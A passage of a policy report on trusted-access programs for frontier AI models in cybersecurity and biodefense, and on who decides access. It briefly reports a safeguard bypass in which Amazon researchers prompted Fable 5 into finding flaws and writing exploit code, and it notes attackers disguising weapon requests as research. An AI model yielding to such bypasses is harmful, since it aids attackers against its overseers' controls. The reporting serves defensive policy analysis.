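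The last measure matters because defenders gain only from fixing flaws that someone would otherwise have attacked. Fixing 1,000 flaws prevents far more harm if attackers would have found 300 of them than if they would have found only ten.

VulnCheck has found attacks on only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery it traced to Anthropic, and argues that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the program worked and people fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or if attackers never wanted those flaws. Telling these explanations apart requires starting with the attacks. When criminals use a new zero-day, the developer could check whether its model had already found that flaw, and Anthropic could prove it by revealing details that match a hash it published earlier. Frequent matches would mean that the model finds the flaws attackers use, and that slow repairs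 are leaving defenders open to attacks they could have prevented.

Some evidence suggests that other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The people who found those flaws were at least willing to have them fixed, whereas an attacker would have kept them secret.

### Paying for repairs

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations. Its Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August, is almost nine times as large but provides Claude credits. Anthropic plans to fund patches for known flaws in widely used projects, methods other projects can copy for automating scans and repairs, and designs that resist whole classes of attack. It is starting with a few large pilot grants.

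Credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but only the $4 million of these $39 million can pay a volunteer to take a month off work to review them. The European Commission is preparing an Open Source Maintenance Instrument, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*, which could eventually provide steadier support.

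Security managers seem to have noticed the same imbalance in their own organizations. When Echo surveyed more than 80 senior American security leaders in July, 37% said the biggest barrier to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could repair. Only 11% planned to invest in more scanning next.

### Letting the model write the patch

Models can also speed up the repairs. HotHardware reports that Claude Security's customers used a public model to patch 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. Open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of Anthropic's findings by about the same time. The two sets of flaws may differ a lot in difficulty, but Claude Security's customers also own their code and can decide for themselves when a patch is good enough.

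Someone still has to read each patch, as the faulty change proposed to curl's team shows. A patch can also remove a flaw and break something else. ENISA (2026) reports that the organizations it consulted expect more frequent patches to cause more service disruptions. An update that stops a medical system from working may be as bad for a hospital as a minor attack, so hospitals have good reason to test updates first.

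Automation is most useful for work that a person can check quickly. A model can write a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards, remove duplicate reports, or adapt an approved patch to older versions of a program. A maintainer can check a failing test in minutes, but may need hours to judge whether an unfamiliar change is safe.

### Changing the timetable

Maintainers who can't keep up want more time, and Anthropic already considers their workload and the severity of a flaw when it decides whom to contact. Holding back a report has much the same effect as extending a deadline, because the disclosure period doesn't start until the maintainer hears about the flaw. This eases the maintainer's workload but leaves the flaw open, and nobody outside Anthropic can start on a workaround. ENISA's stakeholders think attackers are likely to have exploits before fixes are out, which makes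 long delays riskier than they used to be.

A single deadline for every flaw makes little sense under these conditions. Developers could report severe flaws in widely used software immediately, with a tested patch attached, and hold minor ones until the project's maintainers ask for more. This depends on reliable severity ratings, so a person should confirm the rating before a report goes to the front of the queue.

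The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting vulnerabilities, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that organizations may struggle to investigate and report so many in time. ENISA may also struggle to process their reports. The European Commission has proposed changes to the reporting platform.

NHS England, which runs England's public health service, reacted to reports from Glasswing by removing public access to some of its code. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, argues this was wrong, and British government guidance from May 14 rejects closing code as a substitute for securing it. Closing a repository doesn't remove the flaws in its code, and anyone who copied the code beforehand can still search it. Models can now also analyze compiled programs, so hiding the source gives less protection than it used to.

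A more lasting way to shorten the queue is to prevent flaws. Memory-safe programming languages automatically block most memory errors like the one in FreeBSD, and Anthropic suggests using its models to rewrite old software in them. Rewriting is slow and can introduce new logic errors, but one careful rewrite of a small library that many devices depend on could save its maintainers from years of individual reports.

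## Early access for defense against biological threats

OpenAI and Anthropic also run trusted access programs for biology, where a capable model could help one person design a vaccine and another make a weapon. As in cybersecurity, the developers vet applicants, remove some blocks for those they approve, and can withdraw access later. But a vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, whereas a software patch can reach millions of machines overnight. A head start of a few months therefore helps biological defenders less than it helps cyber defenders, and it helps some biological defenders much more than others.

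### What defenders would do

Laboratories buy much of their synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Companies that screen orders have traditionally compared them with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, so they could miss a new design that does similar harm but has a different sequence. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building software to screen sequences by their likely function instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, Fourth Eon plans to test whether GPT‑Rosalind, OpenAI's model for life sciences research, can analyze sequences and write threat assessments.

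Models could also help detect outbreaks. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) suggests using them with metagenomic sequencing, in which a laboratory reads the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, without deciding beforehand what to look for. Most of the sequences will be harmless, and a model could pick out the few that an expert should examine. The plan also covers clean-air technology and better respirators, which can work against germs nobody has identified yet.

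For treatments, some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1 design binders, proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, and two outside organizations tested them in the lab. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. For three of the targets, including a protein from the deadly Nipah virus, Anthropic says the designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in a public competition. But the Nipah comparison covers only designs aimed at one part of the protein, and a competition entry aimed at another part did about as well. Designing a good binder is also only the first step in developing a medicine.

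### Why the same help can serve a weapon

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses two examples to explain why filters have trouble separating medical research from work on a weapon. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Skilled attackers know that filters have this trouble and can disguise their requests as ordinary research.

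OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) set out a cautious default for the public. On dual-use topics such as virology, the company would train its models to explain the science but withhold step-by-step instructions and help with failed experiments. A novice probably can't turn a general explanation into a working procedure, though an expert can still use it. But the default also denies honest researchers help when an experiment goes wrong, which is often when they need it most.

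Anthropic was stricter with Fable 5 because it judged that the model could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere. At launch, it redirected almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August 2026, better filters cut these redirections by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

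Outsiders have little evidence of how often people try to misuse AI models to develop biological weapons. In September, Anthropic said it had found cases in which people could have used its systems to work toward such weapons. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the claim met some skepticism.

### What changes from software

Installing the wolfSSL patch stops a device from accepting forged certificates. A harmful biological design exploits the human body, which nobody can patch, so defenders have to make a separate countermeasure, such as a vaccine or an antiviral drug, and get it to people. They also can't recall a design once others have copied it.

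AI can speed up the search for candidate drugs much more easily than it can speed up testing them. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the final test will remain "real lab work" for a while, as Business Standard reports. After the lab work, researchers run trials in people and have to wait to see whether a treatment works and whether it causes harm. When OpenAI launched GPT‑Rosalind in April 2026, no drug that AI had fully discovered or designed had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually precede approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

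Trusted users in biology also get less freedom than those in cybersecurity. Approved red teams may write working exploits. The nearest equivalent in biology would be making a pathogen more dangerous in order to study the threat. OpenAI's biodefense plan excludes dangerous research of this kind, known as gain-of-function research, from its approved uses.

Many of the trusted users are laboratories that already follow safety rules. Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024* (2024) describes the four biosafety levels, which set the practices, equipment and facilities a laboratory needs for a given germ. UMBC's guide *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* describes a US policy that, from May 6, 2025, required all federally funded life sciences research to be assessed for possible misuse.

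These rules give a developer evidence that it rarely has in cybersecurity, such as a committee's approval of a particular project. But biosafety levels mostly concern containing germs and reveal little about a scientist's intentions. A team that designs proteins only on computers may not have a laboratory to inspect.

### A vaccine candidate and the head start

To meet the head-start condition with a vaccine, defenders would have to finish design, testing, approval, manufacturing and vaccination before attackers get an equivalent model.

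OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that a new drug takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from target discovery to US approval. AISI put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months, though it measured this on hacking tasks and the lag in biology may differ. Even 10 years is about 17 times as long as seven months. If a model cut years of early research to a week, the drug would still need trials, which alone can take longer than the defenders' head start.

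Emergency vaccines are much faster. The UK authorized Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine on December 2, 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. That is 112 days longer than AISI's high figure. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to cut the time to 100 days. That would be about three weeks shorter than AISI's low figure, but it is only a goal, and most people would still be waiting for their injections on day 100.

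Both of these periods also begin once scientists have identified the germ. If an attacker designs a new one, defenders may not see it until people are sick, and the head start could be long over by then. The most useful vaccine candidates to develop during the head start are therefore ones that target a whole family of viruses. Researchers could take such a candidate through early safety trials and prepare a factory, then adapt the vaccine when an outbreak begins.

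The condition is too strict in one respect, because an attacker who gets an equivalent model still has to physically produce a biological weapon, whereas they could use a software exploit almost at once. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called access to laboratories and sensitive materials a barrier, though not an absolute one. The time needed for production gives defenders longer to prepare, though how much longer is unknown. The extra time is probably shortest against a state that already has a weapons program.

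On timing alone, DNA screening companies have a stronger case for early access than most vaccine projects. They can update their software almost as quickly as a browser maker can, and each update applies to every later order. An attacker could still order from a DNA supplier that doesn't screen, so AI developers should try to reach many suppliers at once.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

In June 2025, OpenAI promised vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models" for biology. It has since created several routes.

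| Program | Who can apply | Partners named by the developer | Defensive results in its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | None | None |
| GPT‑Rosalind | Organizations doing research with clear public benefit; US only until September 11, 2026 | Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute, Thermo Fisher Scientific | None; tests of research skills |
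| Rosalind Biodefense, and related government access | Teams with defensive projects, worldwide; selected US and allied government bodies | Fourth Eon, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, CEPI | None |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organizations with a verifiable identity and a suitable research purpose | None | None |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences professionals; only US organizations at first | None; first participants enrolled | None |

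The oldest of these programs loosens the safeguards without offering a separate model. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, approved customers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, while blocks on weaponization stay in place. OpenAI considers each customer's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. Applicants have to request the form from an OpenAI account representative, so only organizations that already have a representative can apply.

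OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, tested the specialized model GPT‑Rosalind on unpublished RNA sequences and compared it with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95% of the experts at predicting what a sequence does, and about 84% at writing new sequences. On LABBench2, a set of research tasks, it outperformed the general-purpose GPT‑5.4 on only 6 of 11 tasks. These scores suggest that the model is a useful assistant, but they don't measure whether it better protects anyone against an outbreak.

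OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense on May 29, 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). OpenAI pays for approved developers' access and helps them launch their tools. Lawrence Livermore is examining whether models can help its scientists choose better drug candidates before simulation and laboratory testing. The Johns Hopkins laboratory plans to use GPT‑Rosalind to screen altered enzymes faster. CEPI got access for its vaccine work during an Ebola outbreak. These are plans or early work, and the announcement reports no new vaccine, drug or detected outbreak.

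Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, while all other safeguards stay on. In September, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants together with the US government and was working with the government to admit more organizations in the US and abroad. The participants' names aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the first were vaccine developers or ordinary drug companies.

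The distinction matters because both companies' programs also serve commercial drug research. Better cancer drugs would be valuable, but a delay in designing one doesn't shorten defenders' head start over attackers. The sponsored projects in Rosalind Biodefense fit this report's meaning of early access for defense much better than general customers' use of GPT‑Rosalind does.

### Managing specialized biological models

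Scientists also use models trained on DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. Such a model might predict a protein's shape or propose a new sequence, and researchers often publish its weights. A developer's rules for Claude or GPT‑Rosalind don't apply to these tools.

Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security. It proposes a tiered system that matches the controls on each tool to its risk. Tools that add little risk can stay open, and only validated users would get the dangerous ones. Carter and Butchello argue that managed access also lets developers oversee how people use a tool, which they can't do after publishing its weights.

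The proposal, which draws on more than 20 interviews, still needs an agreed way to decide which tools are dangerous. In early 2026, NTI said it would next define the risk tiers and help build a platform to demonstrate managed access. CEPI, which is a trusted user of OpenAI's model, is planning a similar system for its own Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a shared collection of data and AI tools for researchers, health officials and vaccine manufacturers. It intends to set access to each tool or dataset according to how easily someone could misuse it.

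Managed access works best before a model's release, but restricting a general model's help with biology can still reduce the danger from tools that are already public. Mythos 5.1 designed its binders with open-source tools, and Anthropic also used it to speed up seven open-source biology models, including Evo 2, which works with DNA. An attacker could download these tools too, but might need a capable general model to use them well.

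A developer can also control what future models learn. Axios reports that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data. A policy paper in *Science* discusses such data controls, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) presents them as a complement to NTI's controls on tools. Data controls would be especially useful for open-weight models, since a developer can leave out dangerous data before publishing the weights.

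### Is an institution's name good evidence?

OpenAI relies heavily on institutional affiliation. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable organization and a research purpose that matches its mission. The organization must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against dishonest insiders, and a named person responsible for them. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can end its access at any time.

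Affiliation with an institution is useful evidence that a user is legitimate, because the institution has a history and colleagues may notice when someone orders materials that don't fit a project. A question about growing viruses is easier to trust from a vaccine institute than from an anonymous account. The institution also provides someone to contact if something goes wrong.

An institution can vouch for its work more easily than for each member of its staff. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefense laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before he could face charges. A government could also place its weapons scientists in a genuine institute with a public-health mission, and Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programs.

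Requiring an affiliation also excludes people for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are. An independent biologist can't meet OpenAI's requirement for a verifiable organization, whatever her record. A four-person university laboratory in a poor country could meet it, but might struggle to separate privileged roles among so few people. The laboratory would also have to promise to cover OpenAI's costs if it broke the rules and someone outside the agreement was harmed as a result, a risk that a large drug company has lawyers and insurance to handle.

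Cheaper access solves only part of the problem. Anthropic is offering 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions worldwide (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). But its separate program of free research credits doesn't include nonpublic models, and Anthropic considers whether applicants belong to a research institution. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense is more promising for small teams because OpenAI sponsors access and accepts "other qualified research teams" as well as universities and companies. However, OpenAI doesn't say what would qualify a team that has no established institution behind it.

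NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* recommends balancing biosecurity with equitable access, and calls for public funders such as the US National Institutes of Health to support shared platforms for biological design tools. A small laboratory could then use a tool without buying the hardware or running its own security program. An independent researcher could apply with a host university that supervised the project, or send a question to an approved laboratory and receive only the results.

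Developers could also give more weight to evidence about the project itself, such as a biosafety committee's approval, a funder's review and a list of the people who will use the model. This evidence is more informative about the planned work than a university's name. Small laboratories can supply some of it, and large ones should have to supply it too.

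## Who decides who can be trusted

AI developers decide nearly all applications to their trusted access programs. In 2026 the US government began to influence these decisions, first by objecting to Anthropic's plans and later through an executive order and export controls. An applicant who thinks a decision is wrong can usually do little except apply again.

### Who holds the decision now

| Decision | Who makes it | What someone who disagrees can do |
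|---|---|---|
| Admission to Anthropic's Defense or Red Team tier | Anthropic | Reapply after seven days |
| Admission to Anthropic's Specialized tier | Anthropic, which reviews each application with the US government | Reapply after seven days |
| Narrowing or ending a partner's access | Anthropic, at its sole discretion | Anthropic describes no appeal |
| Whether a new model is a "covered frontier model" under US policy | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The executive order describes no appeal |
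| The first partners for such a model | The developer, together with the government if the developer opts in | The order gives nobody a right to sue |
| Access for foreign nationals under export controls | The US Commerce Department | Comply and argue for a reversal, as Anthropic did |

Reapplying is a poor substitute for an appeal. Anthropic recommends that applicants reapply if their circumstances have changed or they have stronger evidence, but a testing firm that sent good evidence the first time and got a careless reviewer has nothing to add. Anthropic promises to email a decision or a request for more information. It doesn't promise to explain a refusal, and it doesn't describe any review by people outside the company. Applicants can download a copy of what they submitted, which they could give to an outside reviewer if there were one.

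Losing access can do more damage than never getting it, because a partner may be halfway through testing a client's network. Anthropic's seven-day rule applies to applicants it has turned down, and the company doesn't say whether the rule also covers partners it has removed.

Anthropic doesn't explain whether government officials can veto applications to the Specialized tier or only advise on them, so it isn't clear who makes the final decision. A rejected company may not know whom to persuade.

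### The US government's growing role

In April 2026, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos Preview, bringing the total to about 120. The White House objected, mainly over security, according to *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A single unnamed person said some officials also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model. An administration official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House opposed the plan (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*).

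Security is a reasonable ground for objecting. But if the government really was worried about computing power, it was acting partly as a customer that wanted fewer other customers.

Five weeks later, on June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed adding. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a participating developer can ask the government whether its new model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber ability. The developer can then give the government the model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

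The executive order rules out a mandatory license for new models, but Mondaq's legal analysis *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* concludes that the government now has a role in deciding who gets early access. It adds that joining the voluntary framework may be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that declines risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny.

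Thirty days is about a quarter of a four-month head start. The White House earlier considered a 90-day review, which would have used up three-quarters of it. A month's delay harms defenders less if the government uses the time to fix its own systems, or if the developer needed the time for safety tests anyway.

The order could also help some defenders that developers have neglected. It gave CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, 30 days to issue directives and guidance, partly to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. If several access programs find the same flaw in the Linux kernel, the clearinghouse could send the maintainers a single report.

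The government had trouble with its own access at the time. On June 10, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology leaders at federal agencies had no clear direction from the White House on how to get and use Mythos. CISA's deadline was still three weeks away, but a rural hospital would presumably need more guidance than a federal agency does.

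### What the Fable 5 suspension had to do with trust

On June 12, the government used a much stronger power, export controls, to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The ban applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

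For 18 days, nationality determined who could lawfully use the models, regardless of a user's purpose or record. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone. The identity checks it has since introduced would only partly solve this problem, because they don't cover every user at an approved company.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this gave attackers nothing new. Weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

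Anthropic obviously wanted the bypass to look harmless. But the government and Amazon also had the report and could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the comparison is right, the order prevented defenders from using a tool and did not hinder attackers.

To resolve the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the outcome differently, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could try to meet a standard for blocking one technique, but would have to guess what "alignment" with US interests requires.

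The restrictions on Mythos 5 ended in stages. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on June 26 the government sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to release the model to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. This is the clearest public case of the US government approving the users of a defensive model, though Anthropic may have proposed the names. Anthropic had said its other models were unaffected, so partners could probably keep using the older Mythos Preview in the meantime.

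The government stayed involved after the controls ended. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The unpublished framework

Officials presented the finished framework to selected companies on August 4. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Several officials would take part in each review, and no single agency would be clearly responsible. Many companies with less advanced models would probably fall outside the process.

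The White House decided not to publish the document. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) later reported, in September, that companies couldn't scan or photograph it at the meeting, so participants relied largely on memory. Fortune (2026) reported that the list of trusted partners was unknown to the public and much of the industry. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described strong demand for places on the list. A company could therefore want a place without knowing what the conditions were, who would assess it or how to object.

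There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. A published test of hacking ability could show an adversary what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to do well on it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted this in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". That distinction seems right, because an applicant can learn who decides, what evidence counts and how long a decision takes without seeing any test questions.

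Secrecy may also weaken the program. Semafor reported that people in the industry feared that companies without a briefing would stay out because they knew too little about it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Leaving it to the developers

The best argument for letting developers decide is that they know the most about their models. They learn what a new model can do months before anyone else, see how partners use it, and can switch off an account in minutes. They can also tailor safeguards to each partner's work, which an outside official who could only approve or deny access could not do.

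A developer knows much more about its model than about the applicant. It may not know that a respectable testing firm is a front for a foreign intelligence service, while a government might know this. Running the model also doesn't guarantee that the developer will notice misuse. One group reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks without the developer noticing.

Supporters also argue that developers should decide because they bear the liability. This argument is weaker, because most of the harm from a bad approval would fall on other people. If an impostor used a partner's account to shut down a hospital, the developer would lose customers and might face lawsuits, but patients would suffer the immediate harm. Courts have had little chance to settle how much a developer would owe those victims. OpenAI's biology terms also shift some of the company's risk to its partners.

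Developers also have a financial reason to favor some applicants. Axios observed in June that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous capabilities while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both companies were considering going public. A bank that will spend millions on a developer's other products is a more attractive partner than a town water department. This can affect who gets access even if the developer acts in good faith, because its sales staff already know the bank and can explain why the bank's application matters.

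Technical knowledge also isn't enough to decide whether the bank or the water department should come first. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company didn't think it should be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" or of what has the highest priority. Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* reports that Baker said OpenAI would take some guidance from the White House and wanted to help more than just the largest companies. OpenAI has since broadened access considerably, but it still writes the criteria for access and approves organizations for Daybreak Red, and it chose the first customers for GPT‑6 Cyber.

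### Giving the decision to governments

A cyberattack on a power grid harms people who never chose an AI developer or agreed to its terms. Voters can hold a government responsible for protecting them, and a government can check applicants against intelligence that no company has. It can also weigh foreign policy. When OpenAI lets a Ukrainian ministry use Daybreak during a war, it helps one side defend itself, which is a choice governments normally make.

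Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that the order against Fable 5 met none of these conditions. The letter had arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without specific details of the security concern, and the evidence so far had been verbal.

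That complaint comes from the company that lost the most. A government that believes an attack is close also can't always wait for a full technical report, but emergency powers need a different justification once the emergency is over. Throughout 2026 the administration mostly intervened case by case. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called this a shadow AI policy because it shaped the industry without spelling out rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Semafor that the unpublished framework amounted to a "de facto licensing regime".

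Political grudges could also affect the choice of partners. According to the Journal's April report, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in court over military use of Anthropic's models, and the administration had criticized the company for employing former Biden officials and for its ties to organizations that donate to liberal causes. This doesn't prove that politics motivated the objection to 70 new Mythos users. But when officials don't publish their criteria, outsiders can't tell a security decision from a political one, and an honest official can't show that a refusal was fair.

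The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it helps defend American systems but can use unpatched flaws to break into foreign ones. If the government receives a model a month before other partners, officials could keep some of the flaws they find for intelligence work instead of reporting them. The executive order calls for limits on how the government uses a developer's model, but it doesn't require officials to report flaws they find during the review. A rule could close that gap by requiring the government to tell the software's maker, by the end of the review, about any flaw it finds through early access, unless a body outside the NSA approves a delay.

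Governments also need a standard for cutting off access. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They would score a bypass of a model's safeguards on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because other models could do the same things.

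In June, such a scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about. But companies that would lose money from a suspension are writing the scale, so an outside body like AISI should test whether different reviewers give the same bypass similar scores.

### Handing it to an independent body

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent third-party body, which could bring together private and public organizations, might be the "ideal home" for continued work on large cybersecurity projects. A natural extension would be for this body to also decide who gets Anthropic's models, though the company didn't propose that.

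A security firm could send its evidence to a single body, which would check the firm's identity, competence and authority to test systems, then issue a certificate. The certificate would cover a particular kind of work and expire after, say, a year. Each developer could accept it instead of repeating the checks. Developers already rely on outside organizations for parts of this, such as CREST for accreditation and Persona for identity checks.

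Smaller defenders would gain the most, because a firm with six employees can hardly keep up with separate applications to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The body could also compare whom each developer admits and notice, for example, if all three had admitted dozens of banks but no port authorities.

Shared decisions make mistakes more harmful, though. A firm that Anthropic wrongly refuses can now still apply to OpenAI. If one body decided for every developer, the same mistake would exclude the firm everywhere, and an impostor who got a certificate could use it with all of them.

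It would also be hard to make the body independent. It would need staff who understand models that developers haven't released, and most of those people work for the developers or their partners. It would also need money, which AI companies are the most likely to provide. A board of private and public organizations could let Amazon, Microsoft and Google decide when their competitors get access. Creating a new body could also take longer than the first head start lasts.

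Giving the independent body a smaller role avoids most of these problems. Developers would still make the first decision, and the body would hear appeals and check samples of their decisions afterwards. It wouldn't have to work as fast as the developers, and its mistakes would affect only the cases it heard.

A similar arrangement is already being set up for safety controls. On September 29, six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. They promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and accept outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report from early December, says that the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and that an independent committee, which will assess whether they keep the agreement, is to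 meet by January 31, 2027.

These audits cover what the models do, not who may use them. But an auditor with access to a company's records could also examine 100 refused applications, and the companies could agree to this without a new law or institution. The committee's independence would then depend on who appoints its members and whether it can publish findings a company dislikes.

### Choosing among competitors

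Glasswing's first eleven outside partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which compete for many of the same customers. Cisco, Broadcom and Microsoft also sell security products. A rival that joined on June 2 started eight weeks after the April announcement, and many launch partners had already used the model for several weeks before that. In that time, a security company can fix its own products, learn what the model does well and design new services around it. Axios pointed out that talent, data and infrastructure used to give security firms most of their advantage, and that access to models now matters too.

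Anthropic had a legitimate reason to start with such companies, because their products protect many others. But choosing companies by their reach favors those that are already large. A small competitor with better technology would rank lower because it has fewer customers and, without the model, might then lose customers. Because Anthropic hasn't named most of Glasswing's members, outsiders can't check how many smaller security firms got in.

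Amazon and Google, both Glasswing partners, have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sell its models through their cloud services. Google also runs a competing access program, so joining Glasswing gave it an early look at a rival's best cyber model. These ties don't always work in Anthropic's favor. Amazon had them when its researchers produced the report that led to Fable 5's suspension.

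The conflict is greater when the developer competes with its applicants. Anthropic's Claude Security competes with many security firms' scanners, and Anthropic added Mythos 5 to it before accepting applications for other companies' products under its new verification program. A security firm that now wants approval for such a product has to tell Anthropic what the product does, who uses it and how they interact with it, all of which would be valuable to a competitor.

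Anthropic's scanner has limits similar to those of the products Anthropic now accepts from others, since customers can't direct the model in either case. Anthropic also has a safety reason to ask how a product works. Both concerns would be easier to satisfy if reviewers couldn't share applications with the staff who build Claude Security. An outside auditor could confirm that this separation works.

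Competition law is poorly suited to these problems. In general, a US company can choose whom it does business with, and the law becomes stricter mainly when the company has monopoly power. Anthropic can point out that OpenAI and Google offer similar models. That defense is weaker if every developer chooses the same security firms, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's early partner lists did overlap.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition authority, has at least an indirect role. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October to coordinate federal AI policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the group has 120 days to report on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. That report could cover unequal access to those models,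 and Ferguson would be a natural person to raise it. However, the group can only recommend rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticized it for lacking a durable strategy backed by Congress.

A developer could itself prevent much of the harm by giving competing security firms access on the same day, once they meet the same conditions. If it has room for only a few firms, it could start with ones that serve different sectors and publish the date when their rivals may join.

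### Access for other countries

The leading programs belong to American companies, so governments elsewhere depend on decisions made in the United States. Some of these governments have benefited. OpenAI's government partners include France and Ukraine, and NATO alone has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month. Glasswing's June expansion reached more than 15 countries.

Countries outside these arrangements get only part of the protection. When Poland's response team found flaws in MikroTik's routers, the fixes were useful to anyone who owned one. But Poland's team can't search a Kenyan hospital's network for badly configured logins.

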